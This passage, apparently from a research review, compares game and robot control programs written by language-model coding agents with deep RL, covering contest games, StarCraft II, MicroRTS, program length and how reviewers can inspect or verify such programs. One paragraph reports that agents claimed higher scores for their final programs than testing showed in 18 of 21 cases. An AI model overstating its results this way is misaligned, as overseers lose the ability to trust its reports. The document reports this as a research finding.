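The model then had the program spend its gold on upgrading two main heroes instead of spreading it more widely. The program's rating rose by 148 points, which gave it an expected score of about 70% against the previous version, and it moved up to rank 3. It reached rank 2 after another change let one hero counterattack if an enemy stayed aggressive for long enough.

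Other ideas failed. Using a team of four heroes dropped the program to rank 46, and using the Sacrifice ability unconditionally dropped it to 43. Each time, the model went back to the program's best version.

These changes look more like responses to particular matches than recalled solutions, because they depend on details of a game invented for this contest. They are also easy to explain in words. The finished program is less tidy because it balances its goals with hand-picked numbers, such as a penalty of 5,000 for sending two heroes to one mine and one of 50,000 in a related rule about which mines are open.

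#### More matches helped only a little

GLM-5.3 made little progress on four of the harder games, so the researchers extended those runs to three times the original budget. Two of the four programs improved, but none reached first place.

| Game | Rank at the original budget | Rank at three times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Generals | 17 | 17 |
| Miracle | 26 | 19 |
| LOTA | 22 | 22 |
| AntWar2 | 9 | 6 |

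Even these gains may be partly due to chance. In another experiment, a run on Miracle with what appear to be the ordinary settings and budget reached rank 15, better than the continued run did with three times as many matches. Starting a new run may therefore work as well as continuing an old one, but there are too few runs to be sure.

The same variation makes it hard to interpret another test, in which GLM-5.3 studied matches between other programs instead of its own. Compared with the main runs, its rank improved from 26 to 15 on Miracle but fell from 5 to 19 on AntWar.

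The kind of feedback made a clearer difference. When GLM-5.3 received only the win or loss from each selected match, without the replay, it ranked 11th on Pacman instead of first and 22nd on AntWar instead of ninth. The choice of opponents also mattered, with GLM-5.3 doing worst in all three games tested when it could play only the four strongest programs. If a weak program always loses to the best players, its results probably give little indication of which changes are improvements.

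#### How much the programs search

The study also classified the code of the 84 best programs, one for each combination of game and model. On average, fixed rules and simple scoring formulas made up 79% of the code that decides what to do. Another 13% found paths across the map or did similar work. Code that simulates future moves made up more than a tenth of the total in only seven programs, all of them for AntWar, AntWar2 or Generals.

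This counts against the idea that programs need run-time search to beat opponents, at least at the level of a student contest. But no model came first in any of those three games, and more search might have helped in the other games where the models fell short. Within each game, programs with a smaller share of fixed rules tended to have somewhat higher ratings, but the average rank correlation was a modest 0.35 and does not establish cause. The percentages are approximate because the classification is automatic and depends partly on function names.

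### StarCraft II and Civilization

StarCraft II and Civilization are much larger games, in which a player must build an economy, explore a map and command an army. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of the game, an interface to it and an empty file, and set no budget. When an agent decided it had finished, they tested its program on games it had never seen, with no language model running.

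In StarCraft II, programs written by language models played the game's built-in computer opponents on unfamiliar maps. The programs improved abruptly from one generation of models to the next. At the Elite level, Claude Opus 4.8's programs won no games, and Claude Fable 5's won 59%. GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs, which won 12, 16 and 16 of their 16 games. At the highest level, where the built-in opponent has unfair advantages, Fable 5's programs lost every game, while Astra's three won 16, 5 and 12 games.

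Astra also did best at Freeciv, a free version of Civilization. Each of its three programs won all 16 games against one normal opponent, while Fable 5's average win rate was under 5%.

These results depend on the opponents used in development. Astra's best program developed at the highest StarCraft II level won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels. Two of the programs it developed at the Elite level won every game there, but none of its Elite programs won more than one of six games at the highest level. In Civilization, Astra's programs won 74% of the games with a clear result under seven other sets of conditions, and struggled most with a second opponent.

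Huang and Xiao describe an agent whose StarCraft II program won a game only just before the time limit. The agent replayed the game with extra logging and found that the program had no record of where the enemy's buildings were, so its army was wandering around instead of attacking. The agent added a systematic search of the map, and the program won the same game in a third of the time. The final program won 14 of its 16 test games.

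A correct diagnosis did not guarantee a good program. In a Civilization session, new settlers kept disappearing, and the agent blamed enemy attacks and twice added guards. It then learned from a log message that the settlers were disbanding for lack of food, and fixed the problem. The finished program still won only two of 16 games. In another session, GPT-5.6 Sol worked for about 190 hours and tried some 300 versions, but its program won no games. Two other runs by the same model produced programs that won 12 and 16.

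The agents also overestimated their finished programs. In the study's third game, a dungeon-crawling game that Huang and Xiao wrote and never published, the agent claimed a higher score for its final program than the program got in testing in 18 of 21 cases. Many agents had checked the final version only on games they had already used. When Huang and Xiao gave Fable 5 new games to check against, its programs improved by 12 percentage points on average, but two other models did not clearly benefit from the same change.

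That unpublished game also provides some of the best evidence that author models work out solutions from feedback. Programs written in one attempt succeeded at most 27% of the time on average with any model. Letting the agents experiment with the game raised success rates by 10 to 78 percentage points, and Astra's programs reached 98%.

#### The neural agents in StarCraft II

The study doesn't test the programs against a neural agent, a person or another person's program. Huang and Xiao do cite two older StarCraft II systems that can be compared with them. In 2018, Sun and colleagues reported in *TStarBots* that their agents had beaten the game's built-in opponent at its cheating level in a full game. In 2019, Vinyals and colleagues used deep RL to train AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster, the top league for human players. Code policies written by language models have therefore reached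 the 2018 milestone, but there is no evidence yet that they can play at AlphaStar's level.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), from the same period, is a much smaller task, limited to controlling units in short battles. Each unit has to act on what it can see itself, without central control. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses SMAC to compare deep RL methods.

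In 2024, Deng and colleagues developed LLM-SMAC, in which a language model writes a decision tree for these battles. According to Lv and colleagues, its programs win almost every battle, on both simple and complex maps. But *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) points out that deep RL agents also come close to the maximum win rate, and describes LLM-SMAC as using one central program with information about the whole battlefield. That setup removes much of the task's difficulty, so similar win rates don't mean the two approaches are equally good.

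### MicroRTS and the comparison with deep RL

MicroRTS is a simplified strategy game made for research, in which players collect resources, train units and fight on a grid. A recent winner of its yearly competition, RAISocketAI, is a deep RL agent that Goodfriend described in a 2024 paper. This makes MicroRTS the best of the strategy games for comparing code with a strong neural player.

In *InnateCoder* (2025), Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues asked a language model for 120 programs in a small language designed for MicroRTS. These programs played badly, but they contained useful pieces, such as a loop that trains workers at the base. The system split the programs into thousands of pieces and kept one piece from each group that behaved alike. It then built new policies by hill climbing, much as Liu and colleagues did for Karel, but about 60% of the time it replaced part of a program with one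 of these pieces instead of random code. The policies improved by playing against earlier ones.

Moraes and colleagues tested nine randomly chosen policies against three competition winners on four maps. The table gives their average win rates, with a draw counting as half a win. COAC and Mayari are programs written by people.

| Source of the pieces | Against COAC | Against Mayari | Against RAISocketAI |
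|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 71% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 44% | 58% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 46% | 73% |

The policies built from both models' pieces won most of their matches against RAISocketAI, a competition-winning deep RL agent that had more computing power for training. But the result depends heavily on where the pieces came from. The policies built from GPT-4o's pieces lost to RAISocketAI more often than they won, even though the two language models were about equally useful in the paper's other tests. Each row has only nine policies, so some of these differences may be chance.

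*InnateCoder* also compares its code policies with PPO on one 16×16 map, with 300 million steps of training for each side. The code policies won more than 70% of the matches. The conditions slightly favored PPO, because each network trained for only one side of the map while the code policies had to play from either. Training a network took about three days with a graphics processor, and finding a code policy took less than 36 hours on an ordinary processor.

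One of the policies that beat all three competition winners is only 23 lines long. It trains workers and long-range units early, as long as there is no fighting, and later switches to lighter units that are faster to produce. It can be this short partly because the language has built-in commands, such as "harvest" and "attack", that already contain a good deal of skill. The same was true of the robot programs that used ready-made actions.

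Only two of the studies in this section include matches or scores for a deep RL agent trained on the same game.

| Study | Games | Compared with | Deep RL included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hennes and colleagues | Rock-paper-scissors, Leduc hold'em | Simple programs, a poker solver, language models | Yes, but a weak agent |
| Lv and colleagues | Ring wrestling | Random play, programs from simpler prompts | No |
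| Lou and colleagues | Text games | Language models | No |
| Murphy | Board and card games | A language model, search with the true rules, random play | No |
| *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* | 12 contest games | Human-written programs | No |
| Huang and Xiao | StarCraft II, Civilization | Built-in opponents | No |
| *InnateCoder* | MicroRTS | Human-written programs, RAISocketAI, PPO | Yes |

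(LLM-SMAC is missing from the table because the comparison with deep RL comes from other papers.)

MicroRTS therefore provides the only direct evidence here that code policies can match a strong neural opponent. But the game suited programs even before language models wrote them. Human-written programs won two of the three competitions in the test, and Moraes and colleagues regard program search as the leading approach to the game. Code may have less of an advantage in a game such as StarCraft II, where a neural agent has reached the top human league.

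## Which kinds of task growth code policies survive

The growth premise is that code policies still match deep RL as tasks get harder. Taken literally, it can't fail, because anyone can write out a trained network as code. The cart-pole network that Kundu trained would become a Python file containing 4,610 numbers, with the same score as before. The premise only becomes a real claim if the program has to stay small. For a task T, the quantity that matters is the length of the shortest program that does well enough:

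L(T) = min { |p| : R(p, T) ≥ R*(T) − ε }

Here |p| is the length of program p, R(p, T) is its average return, R*(T) is the best return that any method is known to reach, and ε is the shortfall a developer would accept. The growth premise is that, as tasks get harder, L(T) stays below some limit that a reviewer can handle.

A program's length has to include any numbers it fits to data. The kernel regression that Zhang and colleagues obtained for HalfCheetah used 10,000 recorded steps. If it stores them all, it holds about 230,000 numbers, while a PPO network with two layers of 64 units has fewer than 6,000 for the same robot. Numbers that the program fits while running have to be included too. Otherwise, a few hundred lines that train a network in a copy of the simulator, and then act with it, would count as a short program. Length also depends on the programming language, since built-in commands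 such as "harvest" helped keep the best MicroRTS policy to 23 lines.

Nobody can calculate L(T) in practice. In general, no algorithm can find the shortest program for a job, because some candidates run forever and no test can always identify them. A time limit on each action removes that obstacle, but the number of candidates still multiplies with every added character. Researchers therefore have only upper limits on L(T), set by the programs found so far. Simplifying a program can lower the limit. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, the last stage of development removes parts of the best controllers and tests what remains on new starting conditions, longer runs and changed environments. A failed search sets no lower limit, because it may have missed a shorter program.

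### Tasks whose programs stay short

Bouncing balls are the clearest case. If a ball at position x moves sideways at speed v between walls at 0 and W, its position after t steps is

x(t) = W − |((x + vt) mod 2W) − W|

This one line works for a court of any width and any number of bounces, so a bigger game doesn't need a longer program. Similarly, breadth-first search, which plans a route by exploring a map outward from the start, needs about a dozen lines of code whether the map has a hundred cells or a million, although a larger map takes more time and memory to search.

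Zhang and colleagues tested some tasks at more than one level of difficulty. In Spread, simulated agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. The coding agent needed about 2,500 environment steps to reach the target return with three simulated agents, and about 3,200 with five. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, needed roughly three million in both cases. SeqWM, which learns a model of the environment, needed 170,000 steps with three agents and 2.4 million with five.

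Their results on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, show a larger difference. On the easiest of six tasks, going to a red ball, networks trained on recorded demonstrations succeeded in 90% to 99% of tests. On the hardest, which combines many kinds of instruction, the best network succeeded in 45%. Given the same demonstrations and the environment's source code, the author model wrote programs that succeeded in 96% of tests on the hardest task and every time on the other five. With the source code and no demonstrations, its programs succeeded every time on all six. The instructions come from a small artificial grammar, so a program can still parse them as the number of combinations grows.

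Recognizing objects in photographs seems to be the opposite case. Nobody has written a short program that does it well, and the networks that do typically have millions of parameters. Weng doubts that pure Python could solve ImageNet, and although this is unproven, a developer would be unwise to count on finding such a program.

Code also seems to gain less than deep RL from additional data. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues gave the author model between 1% and 100% of a set of recordings. The programs' scores rose only from 41.0 to 42.7, on a scale where random play is 0 and an expert is 100. Scores for CQL, a deep RL method that learns from recordings, rose from 40.9 to 49.1. The recordings came from a mediocre controller, and the programs did about as well as it did, however much data the author model had.

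### Is the author too weak, or is code the wrong form?

When a code policy falls short of deep RL, the language model that wrote it may have missed a good short program, or no such program may exist. If the model was too weak to find one, different models should get very different scores on the same task, and newer models should close the gap with deep RL. If no such program exists, strong models and human programmers should all stall at similar scores, and further gains should require much longer programs, stored numbers or embedded neural networks.

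The wrong-form explanation is easier to refute than to confirm. One good short program refutes it for a given task, but even many failures could be due to weak authors or too little feedback.

*DiPRL* describes a failure that could easily pass for a limit of short programs. It studies small if-else programs that an algorithm trains directly, without a language model. An earlier method of this kind trains a weighted blend of many programs and then keeps only the most likely one. On a task where Ant has to reach random goals, the score dropped sharply at that point and never recovered, although training continued for as long again. The paper shows that the loss is

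loss = m × (Q_deleted − Q_kept) / (1 − γ)

averaged over the states that the final program visits. The symbol m is the share of the blend that went to the deleted programs, and the Q terms are the future rewards that the deleted and kept programs would lead to. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. *DiPRL* pushes m towards zero during training, so that little is left to delete, and reports scores comparable to those of neural networks. At least part of the earlier failure therefore came from the search method and not from the form of the policy.

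### Four authors on the same 16 tasks

EvoPolicyGym, the July 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, allows a more direct test because it gives several coding agents the same tasks. The agents were GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all in Claude Code. The 16 environments include classic control problems, MuJoCo robots, mazes, robot arms and driving.

Each agent starts with a simple program and a budget of 128 episodes. It decides when to submit a new version and how many episodes to spend on it. A server runs the program and returns the scores, a record of every step and any error messages. A program that crashes still uses up its episodes. The agent never sees the episodes used to choose and score its final version. Each agent had only one run per task, and there was no deep RL baseline.

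To combine the tasks, the researchers rescale each score so that random play is 0 and the best of the four agents is 1:

normalized score = (agent − random) / (best agent − random)

They also divide the tasks by what a good program needs. In five, the agent has to build new components, such as a memory of the maze or a way to find the road in an image. In the other 11, a simple type of controller often exists already, and progress comes mainly from tuning its numbers.

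| Agent | Tasks that need new machinery | Tuning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The gap is widest in three mazes with locked doors. GPT-5.5 and Opus scored above 0.9 out of 1 in all three, while MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored zero in all three. Programs can therefore do well in these mazes, and the failures came from the models that wrote them. Opus used the same coding tool as the two models that failed, so the tool doesn't explain the zeros. One zero from a single run could be bad luck, but zeros in all six runs probably aren't.

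BipedalWalker, which counts as a tuning task, shows a similar gap. GPT-5.5 scored 249. The other three scored between −16 and −97 and never found a workable gait to tune.

#### Which edits helped

Wang and colleagues also classified the agents' edits by removing the numbers from each program and comparing the remaining structure. Structural edits, such as adding the rule that broke the repeating loop in Breakout, produce a new structure. Parametric edits, such as lowering the walker's speed threshold, keep the previous one. An edit succeeds if it raises the agent's best score so far on the hidden episodes used to choose the final version.

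| Agent | Structural edits, new machinery | Structural edits, tuning | Parametric edits, tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41% of 37 | 38% of 48 | 61% of 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% of 31 | 26% of 123 | 21% of 58 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 10% of 39 | 25% of 100 | 25% of 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3% of 132 | 30% of 112 | 38% of 21 |

(On the tasks that need new machinery, the four agents made only one parametric edit between them.)

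These rates depend partly on how often an agent submits, so it helps to count the successes too. On the tasks that need new machinery, GPT-5.5 and Opus each made about 15 successful edits, and the other two models made about four each. On the tuning tasks, all four made roughly 40. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried 132 new structures on five tasks, so its failures were not due to too few attempts. The weaker models could improve a program that already worked, but they rarely found the structure that a harder task needed.

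#### When all the authors stall together

A normalized score of 1.00 means only that an agent was the best of the four. On Ant, the top three agents scored between 983 and 990, so each has a normalized score of 0.99 or 1.00. But an Ant that stays upright for a whole episode without walking earns about 1,000 points, so these programs may barely walk.

The wrong-form explanation predicts this pattern, in which different authors get stuck at the same score. But an older model wrote a much better program in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, where the rhythmic gait reached 3,162 without a planner after 50,000 steps, or only about 50 full episodes. On HalfCheetah, the best of the four agents scored 606, while Weng's program with a planner averaged 11,837. The reward settings may differ somewhat, but not enough to explain gaps of this size. Weng's agent could run experiments freely on its own machine,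 which may have mattered more than the choice of model.

### Pixels and joints

Code seems most likely to be the wrong form for tasks that involve reading screen images or controlling coupled joints. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested code policies on 170 tasks from 34 games. The programs received only the screen image as input, and the game kept running while they worked. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, wrote each program and could try up to eight versions for a minute each.

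The programs made 47.8% progress on average. A two-billion-parameter neural network trained on 395 other games made 30.9%. This comparison favors the programs, because their figure is the best of up to eight attempts and the network had not been trained on these games. On a subset of 31 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B made 26.5% progress when it played directly and its programs made 32.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

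Qiu and colleagues had the same model develop a program for each task four times. The best of the four made 65.2% progress on average, and the worst made 28.7%. Some of this gap is luck during play, but it suggests that the model could often write a better program than it does in a typical run.

They also trained the network further on Stack, a game in which the player drops moving blocks onto a tower of up to 30 layers. The network's average tower height rose from 1.75 layers to 3.25. In a simulated copy of the game, the retrained networks reached at most four layers on average, but a program written by a person, using the same images and with the same three-second delay, finished the tower in 14 of 16 games. This shows that a game played from images doesn't necessarily need a network, but not that a language model would have found the program, which relied on knowledge of how the simulator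 draws its blocks.

The best evidence that code may be the wrong form for a policy comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests with recorded data. GPT-6 Astra wrote the policies with access to the environment's source code, so a weak author is a less likely explanation for the results than it was in EvoPolicyGym. The table gives average scores for each group of tasks, on the scale used above.

| Tasks | Programs | Best other method |
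|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through a maze | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| Walking an Ant through a maze | 71.7 | 63.0 |
| Kitchen jobs with a robot arm | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| Walking and running robots | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Handling objects with a robot hand | 17.4 | 34.8 |

On the robot hand, a network that just imitated the recordings scored twice as high as the programs. PromptPO's losses were also on robots whose joints have to work closely together. But the programs did well at walking an eight-jointed Ant through a maze, although their scores varied a lot between runs. Astra also couldn't try out its programs in these tests, and trials allowed Weng's agent to get past its first gait.

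### Coupling complexity

Even when a good short program exists, the author has to reach it through a series of edits. Weng suggests that this process has its own limit, which depends on coupling complexity, his term for how many interdependent parts an edit has to take into account. This is the maintenance burden described earlier.

The number of interactions between rules can grow quickly. Twelve rules that all affect one another form 66 pairs that an edit could upset. Grouping them into three modules of four, with one connection between each two modules, reduces this to 18 pairs inside the modules and three connections between them.

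Weng hypothesizes that several things let an author handle more of this complexity. A stronger model can keep track of more interactions, and clearer feedback helps even when the model stays the same. Good tests and replays let the agent check whether an old ability still works by running the program instead of reasoning about it. Modules keep the effects of an edit local, and notes and search tools make up for a limited context. The agent also has to merge old patches into simpler ones to keep a growing program manageable.

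These hypotheses are plausible but untested, and Weng gives no way to measure coupling complexity. Some results fit them. In the student contest games, for example, GLM-5.3 did worse without replays, as the feedback hypothesis would predict. But that experiment didn't measure how entangled the programs were. A proper test would keep the task and model fixed and vary only the tests or the modules.

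If Weng is right, an author will fail to write a good program for some tasks even though one exists, because every repair breaks something else. He points out that his Ant program divides neatly into rhythm, posture, foot contact and planning, and he imagines robots with separate code for joints, limbs, balance and tasks. Other robot tasks may not divide so neatly, since the equation of motion links every joint to the others.

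### When the task changes after the program is finished

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) re-examined four papers that made the common claim that programs cope better than neural networks when a task changes after training. After simple changes to their training, the networks often did as well as the programs. All four papers predate programs written by language models.

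#### Racing on new tracks

The first two papers used a car-racing simulator. The original networks lapped one training track in 54 seconds, faster than the program's 61, but crashed on both new tracks. The program finished both. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks had simply learned to drive too fast for sharper turns. The reward at each step was

β V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V |d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. They lowered β from 1 to 0.5, which makes speed less valuable. Of the networks that learned to complete the training track, 76% then finished one new track and 69% finished the other. On a harder training track, every network that learned to complete it also finished two new ones.

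However, only 13 of 30 networks learned the first training track, and only four of 15 learned the harder one. Speed can't be the whole explanation either, because the program was faster than the cautious networks on the first training track, where they took 77 seconds, and it still coped with the new tracks.

#### Larger Karel grids

In the Karel experiments, policies learned on small grids of at most 12×12 cells and then had to solve the same tasks on a 100×100 grid. One of the original networks saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple PPO network only what Karel programs can sense around the robot, plus the robot's last action. Without the last action, a robot on a staircase can't tell whether it is on its way up or down. The table gives the average return (1 is perfect) on small and large grids.

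| Task | Programs | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with nearby cells and last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The simple network equals or beats the programs on every task. In the maze, a network that sees only nearby cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works at any size. Much of the programs' apparent advantage came from what they could observe rather than from being code. However, a 2021 search method produced these programs. The search by Liu and colleagues later solved all the standard Karel tasks on small grids, so better programs might also do better on large ones.

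#### Tighter parking spaces

The fourth paper's task was to drive out of a parking space, with a smaller gap in the tests than in training. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, while none of 15 networks did. But neither approach was reliable, and the networks had a slightly higher average success rate, at 18% compared with 16% for the programs.

#### Tasks that need a growing memory

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage on tasks that need certain data structures, such as stacks and queues. Both are lists, but a program takes the newest item first from a stack and the oldest first from a queue. Search algorithms use them to track the places they still have to explore. In a program, the list gets longer as the map grows, while a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, has to fit everything into a memory of fixed size. In theory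 such networks can perform any computation, but in practice they have trouble learning to imitate a stack.

One test used mazes with few walls, so that following a wall wouldn't work. After 21 rounds of revision, a language model wrote a breadth-first search that solved both the 20×20 mazes used in development and new 100×100 ones. PPO networks with memory averaged only 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones.

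The comparison is weaker than it looks from the scores. It includes one run of the program search and 30 of PPO. Breadth-first search also jumps between distant cells as it explores, whereas a robot would have to walk from one to the next. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as a proof of concept. A fairer test would use a search that backtracks along its own path, which would still need a stack.

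They suspect that the older racing programs coped with new tracks partly because the search had not optimized them very well for the training track. Coding agents optimize much harder, so their programs may cope less well with new conditions. The obstacle-dodging program that usually failed on a changed grid may be an example.

### Will code policies keep up?

The best reason to expect code policies to keep working as tasks grow is that many of their failures so far have come from the language model that wrote the program or from the search for a better one. These models are improving quickly, and a good program can be reused once someone has found it. On Ant, a language model's first draft scored 382, while later programs written by language models score about 6,000. Programs can also use exact algorithms, so a larger map or a longer series of bounces requires more computation but no new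 code.

The best reason to doubt that code policies will survive task growth is that, in many of the successes, someone else had already solved the hardest part. Simulators supplied exact positions in many of the games, ready-made functions moved the robot arms in CaP-X, and Weng's planner used a copy of the physics engine. Outside simulators, these parts often get harder because images are messier, the physics is unknown and nobody has labelled the objects. There may be no standard method for a language model to apply, and no short program that works. Deep RL, by contrast, can improve with more data and computing time even when nobody knows how to write down the solution.

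Code policies are therefore more likely to keep up when a task grows through larger maps or more combinations of known rules than when it grows through richer images or more closely coupled movements. To test this better, researchers could make one task harder in stages, compare programs written by the same strong language model with a well-tuned deep RL method at each stage, and record the program's length along with both scores. The contest games come closest to such a test, although the ones with longer rules also had more opponents.

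## Whether the programs stay inspectable as they grow

How easily people can inspect a code policy depends on more than its length, because some short programs are harder to follow than some long ones. It also depends on what people want to find out. A reviewer might want to predict the program's next action, trace a failure to the lines that caused it, or prove that the program never does something dangerous. A program can suit one of these purposes but not another. For example, the actions in the stored route through Montezuma's Revenge are easy to predict but hard to explain.

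### Prediction, tracing and proof

The cart-pole rule passes all three tests. Anyone can work out its next action with a pocket calculator, and if the cart runs off the track, the fault must lie in the four coefficients or the way the rule combines them. Proof is easy too. Suppose that the cart has stopped exactly at the right-hand limit and the pole isn't rotating. Then x is 2.4, both speeds are zero, and the rule computes

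s = 2.4 + 19θ

The rule pushes the cart right, over the limit, when s is positive, which happens whenever θ is above −2.4/19, or −0.126 radians. It therefore drives the cart off the track unless the pole leans left by more than 7.2 degrees.

Now take a game policy with about 70 branches, which are points where the program chooses how to continue. Suppose it finds its way through a maze with locked doors and keeps a map of the cells it has seen. To predict its next action, a reader has to follow both that map and the current observation through the search code, which takes much longer than running the program.

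Tracing works better, because a reviewer can log which branches the program took and what it had stored, then work backwards from the mistake. In the StarCraft II example that Huang and Xiao describe, a coding agent rather than a person used this method to find that its program's army was wandering. A reviewer could also prove a narrow property, such as that the program never walks into a wall it has already mapped. Proving that it always finds the exit would require assumptions about every possible maze.

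Weng's Ant program with model-predictive control (MPC) is even harder to inspect. A reader can see the planner's objective in the source, but has to run the simulator with the same random numbers to find out which action it will choose. After a fall, a reviewer can replay the search and may find that the scoring formula favoured speed over balance, or that the fault is in the physics model rather than the rules. Nobody could prove from the source alone that the robot stays upright. But a reviewer can prove that the motors never receive a command outside the range −1 to 1, because the program's final step limits each command to that range (as long as the calculation produces a number).

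| Program | Predict the next action | Trace a failure | Prove a property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole rule | By hand | To the coefficients | Yes, for any single decision |
| Game policy with about 70 branches | By running it | Usually, with a good log | Narrow properties |
| Ant gait with MPC | With the simulator and the same random numbers | To the gait, the scoring formula or the physics model | Limits on the commands, but not on the robot's movement |

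### How large the programs become

Wang and colleagues counted the functions and branches in the programs that EvoPolicyGym selected for each agent. The table gives averages for the five tasks that need new machinery and the 11 that mainly need tuning.

| Agent | Functions (new machinery) | Branches (new machinery) | Functions (tuning) | Branches (tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.2 | 68.2 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
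| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.0 | 77.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 12.8 | 38.2 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.4 | 21.8 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

GPT-5.5's programs had about eight times as many branches on the tasks that need new machinery. The two agents that did well on those tasks also wrote the largest programs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wrote the smallest, scored close to random play. The small programs were mostly the ones that didn't work, which is a reason to doubt that working programs will stay easy to inspect. However, the counts come from one run per task and cover only what the agents happened to write, so shorter programs might do just as well. The counts also leave out learned weights and data files, which can determine much of what a program does.

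A program with 68 yes-or-no branches and no loops has at most

2⁶⁸ ≈ 3 × 10²⁰

paths through it, if every branch is independent of the others. Checking a billion paths per second would take more than 9,000 years.

Reviewing a real program takes far less work than checking 2^68 paths, because branches are rarely independent. A chain of 68 "else if" conditions, for example, has only 69 outcomes. Dividing the program into modules also helps. If it consists of 17 functions with four branches each, every function has at most 16 paths, so there are at most 17 × 16 = 272 paths to check when the functions are tested separately. A set of tests could run all of them in seconds, and the reviewer would then check that the tests' expected results are correct.

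The figure of 272 assumes that each function has a job that a reviewer can state and check separately, such as returning the shortest path to a door. Stored information undermines this assumption, because a function's output may depend on something that another function saved hundreds of steps earlier. GPT-5.5's programs relied on stored information much more on these tasks, with an average count of 48.4 compared with 9.2 on the tuning tasks. They also had an average of 13 loops, and each repetition can add more paths. The number of paths a reviewer would have to check is therefore probably well above 272 and well below 2⁶⁸.

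### Depth and readability in a scheduling program

Developers can also limit a program's size from the start. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, did this for job-shop scheduling, in which a factory has to run each job through several machines and finish all the jobs as early as possible. Their system, ProRL, searches for if-else programs without using a language model. At each decision, the program chooses one of five rules of thumb that factories already use. This is one of the programs it found:

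```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    use MWR    # the job with the most work remaining
elif -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    use LOR    # the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    use SPT    # the job with the shortest next operation
```

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure how uneven the remaining work is across machines, jobs and single operations. All five inputs lie between 0 and 1.

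Hu and colleagues prove that deeper programs can come closer to the best possible policy. Under their assumptions, the best program of depth d falls short by at most

(L_V + L_Q) / (1 − γ) × cᵈ

The depth d is the number of conditions on the longest path. L_V and L_Q measure how sharply future reward can change between similar states, and γ is the discount factor. Each condition shrinks the range of states that the program treats alike by a factor c, which is below 1.

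With five inputs, the limit in the formula falls slowly as the program gets deeper. Halving the range of all five takes at least five levels of conditions, so c is at least 2^(−1/5), or about 0.87. Cutting the limit to a sixteenth would take at least 20 levels, and a full program of that depth has about a million endings. But the limit is only a worst-case guarantee, and a useful program can be much smaller, like the one above with three endings.

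Hu and colleagues capped program depth at four because people find large programs hard to understand. A full program of that depth has 15 conditions containing 90 numbers, but each decision uses at most four of the conditions. Each extra level roughly doubles the size of the program but adds only one condition to trace per decision. Individual decisions can therefore remain easy to trace long after the program has become too large for a reader to predict its overall behaviour.

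On all 16 groups of problems in the main benchmarks, ProRL's readable programs beat a PPO network that chose among the same five rules. They usually did somewhat worse than neural methods that build or improve schedules directly, coming first in only three groups. With 15 jobs and 15 machines, for example, the programs' schedules were 9.1% longer than the best known, compared with 6.5% for the best neural method. The limit on the programs' depth may not be the main reason for this gap, because the programs can only choose a rule, while those networks can choose individual operations.

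### What a solver can check

A solver is software that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, or proves that none exist. It suits programs like ProRL's because each path through an if-else program with linear conditions is a list of linear inequalities. The solver can check that the program never makes a certain choice in certain circumstances by searching every path for a counterexample. A program with four levels of conditions has at most 16 paths.

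The program above is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that a factory wants to know that it always uses MWR when at least 80% of operations are available and ST is at most 0.1. The first condition comes closest to failing when LD is 0 and both AM and JD are 1, which gives

1.00 − 0.84 + 1.20 × 0.8 − 0.84 − 1.84 × 0.1 = 0.096

This is still positive, so the program uses MWR in every state that fits the description.

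Hu and colleagues' own verification example is weaker. They sampled 20,000 states and plotted the program's choices with t-SNE, a method for showing data with many dimensions in two. States where the program chose the same rule formed clear clusters. The plot suggests that the choices are orderly but doesn't prove it, because the sample could miss an exception. If a fault affected one state in 20,000, a random sample of that size would have a 37% chance of missing it.

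A proof about one decision also establishes little about a whole episode. To prove that the cart-pole rule keeps the pole up, a solver would need the equations of motion and would have to apply them over 500 steps. For a physical robot, the proof would be only as reliable as those equations are accurate.

Some kinds of code are much harder for a solver:

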